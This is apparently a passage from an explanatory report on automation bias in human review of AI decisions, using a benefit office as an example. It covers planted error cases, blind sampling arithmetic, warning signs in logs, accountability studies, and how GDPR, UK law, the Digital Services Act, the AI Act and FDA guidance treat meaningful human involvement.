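The office also has to decide what counts as catching an error. In the flight experiment, Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. The office could be stricter and require the caseworker to identify the forged payslip, which would exclude overrides that were right only by luck.

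The choice of errors also affects the result. If managers invent mistakes that are easy to see, every reviewer will do well. The AI's own past mistakes are better material, but the office has only the ones that somebody found, so the most convincing frauds will be missing from the test.

### Planted cases as a way to keep people alert

Airports also plant fake weapons to counter the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The fakes make weapons seem more common, and the messages about them give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

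Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader. In their simulation of ordinary double screening, two people judged each image and a third settled disagreements. The alternative had only one person judge each image at first, and used the time saved to add images that always contained a target. People got feedback on these "catch trials" but not on the other images. The added images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%, which implies about 70 planted images for every 100 others.

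The participants were mostly undergraduates, with 34 in each of two experiments. They looked for a faint letter T among visual noise in one experiment and for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours in the other. In both experiments, catch trials seem to have raised the share of targets found, but with the discs, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%.

Chen and Howe use "sensitivity" to mean how well people can tell images with a target from images without one, rather than the share of cancers found. By that measure, catch trials did not help with the discs, and the evidence that they helped with the letters was weak. People had mostly become more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial of the method.

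Planted cases may still help keep people alert, because this result comes from a comparison with a second reader rather than with nothing. Reporting targets more readily can also be an improvement where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. But if a benefit office planted many fraudulent claims labelled "pay", its caseworkers might delay more valid claims.

Chen and Howe also describe experiments in which people viewed short bursts of images, half of them containing a target, and received feedback. They missed fewer targets afterwards. In one experiment they only traded misses for false alarms, but newly trained airport screeners and specialists who check for cervical cancer also became better at telling targets from harmless images. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. Frequently showing one kind of tool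 helped people find a rarer tool, but frequently showing water bottles did not help them find guns.

Planting many errors and giving immediate feedback can keep caseworkers alert, but it can also make their scores a poor measure of how they normally perform. They come to expect errors, and may catch a smaller share of them once the planting stops. An office that wants to measure normal performance should plant few errors and hold the feedback until the test is over.

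Reviewers may not welcome either use. In the survey *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, 31% of respondents agreed that hospitals should use fictional patients to monitor radiologists and 44% disagreed. The most common concern was time lost from clinical work, at 89%, and 84% expected confusion when a radiologist tried to report an urgent finding about a fictional patient. Only 10% of the people invited responded, so the percentages may not represent radiologists generally.

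### Blind samples

Planted cases show how reviewers handle errors the office already knows about. To find unknown errors, the office can have a second caseworker judge a random sample of real claims without seeing the AI output or the original decision. Where the two decisions differ, a senior colleague investigates and determines the correct one. The office can then estimate how often the AI is wrong, how many of those errors the original reviewer missed, and how many correct outputs the reviewer overrode.

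The sample has to include claims that the AI marked low-risk, because nobody else may look at them closely.

Errors in that pile may be very rare, so the sample has to be large. If a share p of the pile is wrong and the office checks n claims, the chance of including at least one error is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3,000) of including at least one wrong claim. As a rule of thumb, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the error rate.

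| Share of the pile that is wrong | Claims needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Time at two minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

The rule also works in reverse. If the office checks 3,000 claims carefully and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that less than 0.1% of the pile is wrong.

When the AI is wrong on 0.1% of claims, a blind sample of 3,000 contains three errors on average. That is too few to measure the AI's error rate precisely, because a count of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%. It is also far too few to estimate how often the original reviewer catches errors. When the AI is this accurate, blind samples mainly test the AI, and the office needs planted cases to test its caseworkers. When the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, a sample of 2,000 contains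 about 100 errors and can test both.

These calculations assume that the second caseworker never misses an error. If the second caseworker catches only 70% of errors, the chance of finding at least one error in 3,000 claims falls to 88%, and the office would need about 4,300 claims to get back to 95%. The two caseworkers may also make the same mistakes. According to Chen and Howe, earlier research on searching for rare targets found that when one person misses a target, a second person tends to miss it too. If both caseworkers miss an error, their decisions match and the error never reaches the senior colleague.

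The second caseworker also faces the low-prevalence effect, because there is only one error in every thousand claims. Mixing in higher-risk claims and some planted errors, without showing which are which, should help. False alarms also create extra work. If the second caseworker wrongly disputes 1% of the correct decisions, the senior colleague will have to investigate about 30 correct decisions to confirm two or three real errors.

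### Warning signs in the logs

Most review software already records overrides and the time spent on each case. A change in the override rate can be informative if the AI and the types of cases have stayed the same, but the rate by itself proves little.

Chupetlovska, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, propose a warning sign of this kind. It concerns segmentation, in which an AI outlines a tumour or organ on a scan and a radiologist corrects the outline. The Dice score measures how far two outlines overlap:

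Dice score = (2 × shared area) ÷ (area of one outline + area of the other)

If the AI's outline covers 100 pixels, the corrected outline covers 120, and they share 90, the score is 180 ÷ 220, or 0.82. Identical outlines score 1. The guide recommends tracking this score together with the time radiologists spend on corrections. If the same AI model's score rises while correction time falls, automation bias may be the reason.

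The sign is useful because the model has not changed, so improvement in the model cannot explain it. But the scans may have become easier, or radiologists may have become faster with the drawing tool and stopped making corrections too small to matter. Chupetlovska and colleagues say only that automation bias "could be at play", and they do not report how often the sign correctly identifies it. A hospital that sees the sign should have someone outline a sample of the scans without the AI.

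The benefit office could check whether overrides and time per claim are falling together. It should compare similar claims, since an influx of simple ones would lower both. If it assigns claims at random, it can also compare caseworkers. A caseworker who takes four seconds to confirm a claim with a ten-page lease has not read the lease. Longer times are weaker evidence of care because a caseworker can simply leave a claim open on the screen, particularly if they know the office is timing them.

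Pesapane, who led the Milan heatmap test, suggests a simpler record in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026). Radiologists would write one line each time they overruled the AI or it overruled them, and after a year the notes would show where the AI fails in their department. This could reveal the kinds of case an AI handles poorly if someone later establishes who was right. But the notes would omit every error that the radiologist and the AI both made.

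### Tests after a software update

In the editorial that Hall quotes, Clauser proposes that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. The tests are meant to catch changes that could otherwise go unnoticed after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

The benefit office could keep 1,000 past claims with established answers and run every new version of the software on them before caseworkers use it. It should compare the kinds of error as well as the total. Suppose the old version gets 50 claims wrong, 40 of them because of mistakes about who lives in the household. If the new version also gets 50 wrong, but 40 of those are because of mistakes about income, its accuracy is unchanged. But caseworkers who have learned to check household details carefully will now be focusing on them when most of the errors are about income.

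The office would need to keep adding recent claims to the set, and it can take them from blind samples. The test covers only the AI, so a good result would not show that anyone is still checking its output.

### Holding reviewers answerable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in 2000 with a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiment. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. A manager who holds caseworkers accountable only for clearing the queue should therefore not expect them to check more carefully.

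Accountability may have less effect on professionals. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may add little.

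*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable. Both aids were far less accurate than an office would normally accept, so the result may not apply to an AI that is nearly always right.

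To hold caseworkers accountable for accuracy, the office also has to know which decisions were wrong, and planted cases and blind samples can help it find out. It should count both missed fraud and legitimate claims wrongly queried, because a caseworker who gets into trouble only for missed fraud has a good reason to query every doubtful claim.

### Practising with an AI that fails

Teaching students about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in the follow-up to the 1999 flight experiment, but letting trainees see the automation fail might work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 on 24 people who managed a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice, though still not all of it.

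Pesapane wants radiology training to teach doctors to form an opinion before opening the AI output, notice when they are reading faster, and disagree with the AI aloud in meetings. He would judge any course by whether it teaches doctors to notice that a tool is failing in their own department. These proposals are untested, but a hospital could test them by giving trainees cases with planted AI errors before the course, and cases with different errors several months after it. It could then compare their results with those of trainees who had not yet taken the course.

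## What the law requires of human reviewers

Under most of the main laws on human review, the legal treatment of a decision depends on whether a person took a real part in it. If nobody did, the decision may be unlawful, or the person affected may gain extra rights. None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Decisions that only a machine has made

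The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a benefit. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone.

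An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

The word "solely" would be easy to get around if any click counted as human involvement. In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities therefore advised that the involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, a caseworker who accepts every label without opening the file leaves the decision solely automated. The duty falls on the benefit office, not the caseworker, because the office decides how to use the claimants' data.

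The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a penalty for breaking this rule and for giving people too little information about profiling. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. Because the Dutch authority found no human involvement, the case does not show how much would have been enough.

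### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, because it had not refused the loan itself, and the lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

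A company that scored claimants and sold the scores to benefit offices could therefore have the duty itself. But "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and the rate at which caseworkers agree with the score would be a poor measure of it, because even careful caseworkers agree with an accurate AI most of the time. A regulator would learn more by examining what caseworkers looked at and what they did when the score was wrong.

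### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

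Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how it reads those words in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it
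- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The organisation has to ensure that a human reviewer is involved in every decision and should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

The statute is in force, but the guidance on automated decisions is not final. The consultation closed in May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in November.

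Under the draft, occasional spot checks are also not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. If a benefit office pays low-risk claims automatically and sends a random sample to caseworkers, the unsampled payments are still solely automated. Approving a benefit counts as a significant decision, as refusing one does. A British office could pay claims this way with the required safeguards, while one in the EU would probably need a law that authorises it.

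This treatment of samples makes sense for claimants, since checking someone else's claim does not protect them. But it gives an office little credit for one of the better ways to find errors. An understaffed office might learn more from a careful blind sample of 3,000 claims than from 10,000 hurried confirmations, even though only the confirmations have any chance of qualifying as human involvement.

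Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

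### Complaints about removed posts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically, but Article 20 forbids it to decide the user's complaint about the removal solely by automated means. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. Small companies are generally exempt.

Article 20 does not specify how closely staff must review a complaint. A moderator who took a few seconds to approve a second model's decision might satisfy the article's wording but would hardly serve its purpose. The rule also does not protect users who never complain.

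### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who gets public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

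Article 26 separately requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes individual reviewers legally responsible for catching errors.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In the flight simulator, teaching students about it reduced only their commission errors. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so if a developer tries to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that people do oversee the system effectively.

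No regulator can enforce these duties yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, set new dates:

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as benefits, recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
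| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefit office that bought its software in 2026 and never significantly changed it could therefore wait until August 2030. A general duty to train staff in AI already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Employers must now take measures that support staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

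Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law, so the rule could exclude many of the most likely users. The rule does not cover comparing a traveller with their own passport photograph.

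A second person helps only if they judge independently. A second crew member made no difference in the flight simulator study, and people who search the same images tend to miss the same targets. Article 14 requires separate verification but does not require anyone to hide the AI's answer or the first person's verdict. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

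### Software that advises doctors

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses reviewability to help decide which software it regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final but non-binding guidance on a statute that exempts some software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
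2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on it.

Software that marks mammograms or brain scans fails the first condition, so it remains a device however easily a radiologist can check it. For other software, the fourth condition makes the developer responsible for enabling doctors to review its output. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The guidance does not require doctors to carry out the review.

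Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the FDA expects automation bias to increase when doctors have no time to consider other information. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease might be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not be. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained exactly when a decision is time-critical. The time limit in the pathology experiment increased reliance only slightly, but a doctor with seconds to act would barely have time to read a description of validation studies.

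The guidance generally treats a list of options as leaving more room for judgment than a single answer, though it now tolerates a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The experiment with GPT-4 gives some reason to doubt that a list leaves more room, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it was at the top of a ranked list than when it appeared alone.

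### What would count as evidence

The laws differ in whom they hold responsible, so an inspector would have to ask different organisations for different records. The table lists evidence that would help show compliance, though the laws explicitly require only some of it.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides, or one whose score others draw strongly on | Records of what reviewers examined, and proof that they could change the outcome |
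| UK GDPR, Article 22A | The organisation that decides | A record of the reviewer's part in each decision before it took effect, and training records |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The platform | Staff qualifications, records of who handled each complaint, and published figures on reversals |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer for design, the deployer for staffing | Design documents, instructions, training records, and logs naming the people who verified a biometric match |
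| FDA guidance | The developer | Labelling that explains the recommendation and, in some cases, usability tests |

Nearly all of these legal requirements concern the conditions for a good review. A caseworker could have the training, the authority and the whole file, document the review perfectly, and still miss most of the AI's errors.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on reviewers recognizing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which people generally cannot do. Research shows that people often follow bad advice, reject good advice and add biases of their own.

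Green argues that a policy requiring human review can cause harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. Suppose a city council approves software for deciding benefit claims only because caseworkers will check every decision. If the caseworkers catch only 30% of the software's errors, the other 70% go uncorrected in a system the council would otherwise have rejected. When a family wrongly loses its rent money, the council and the software company can also blame the caseworker who clicked "accept".

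Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The evidence since then supports much of the argument, though not the idea that oversight always fails. The hotline screeners in Allegheny County corrected many of their model's mistakes. In Sweden, the MASAI trial tested software and radiologists together, which is close to what Green asks for. Few offices could run a trial with more than 100,000 people, but a test with planted errors would cost far less. Offices would have to repeat the test, because a result from one year is weak evidence of how reviewers will behave after the software or their workload changes.

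### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Even where people add little accuracy, as with the fact-checkers and a stronger AI model, a claimant may need someone to appeal to. An appeal can add facts the software didn't have, such as a letter showing that a lodger has moved out. Social media platforms have reversed many moderation decisions after users appealed. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional using the AI, but that it also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

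Claimants can challenge a decision only if they know how it was made. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that cites trade secrets must submit that claim to an authority or court rather than simply refuse to explain. Many people will still not appeal, so a good appeals process cannot replace checks on the original decisions.

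Reviewers can also add context before anyone complains, as they did at the Allegheny County hotline. To do this, a caseworker needs information beyond the documents given to the AI, such as what they might learn by telephoning a landlord.

The remaining reply to Green's objection is that when someone loses their housing benefit, a person should be able to give reasons for the decision and answer for it. The objection still applies if the reviewer had 30 seconds to decide and a manager who discouraged overrides, because the reviewer would be taking the blame for a decision they barely controlled.

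These replies are a good argument for reviewers who have new information and the power to act on it, but a much weaker one for having a caseworker confirm 10,000 labels. Green's demand for evidence can also apply to the other benefits. An office could check whether claimants know they can appeal, how long they wait, and how often new facts change the result.

Requiring proof that human reviewers improve decisions could also backfire where the law permits full automation. A British office without that proof might remove its caseworkers and rely on the safeguards for automated decisions. Green proposes to prevent this by requiring the agency to justify the algorithm as well as the reviewer, but UK data protection law does not require public approval before an office automates.
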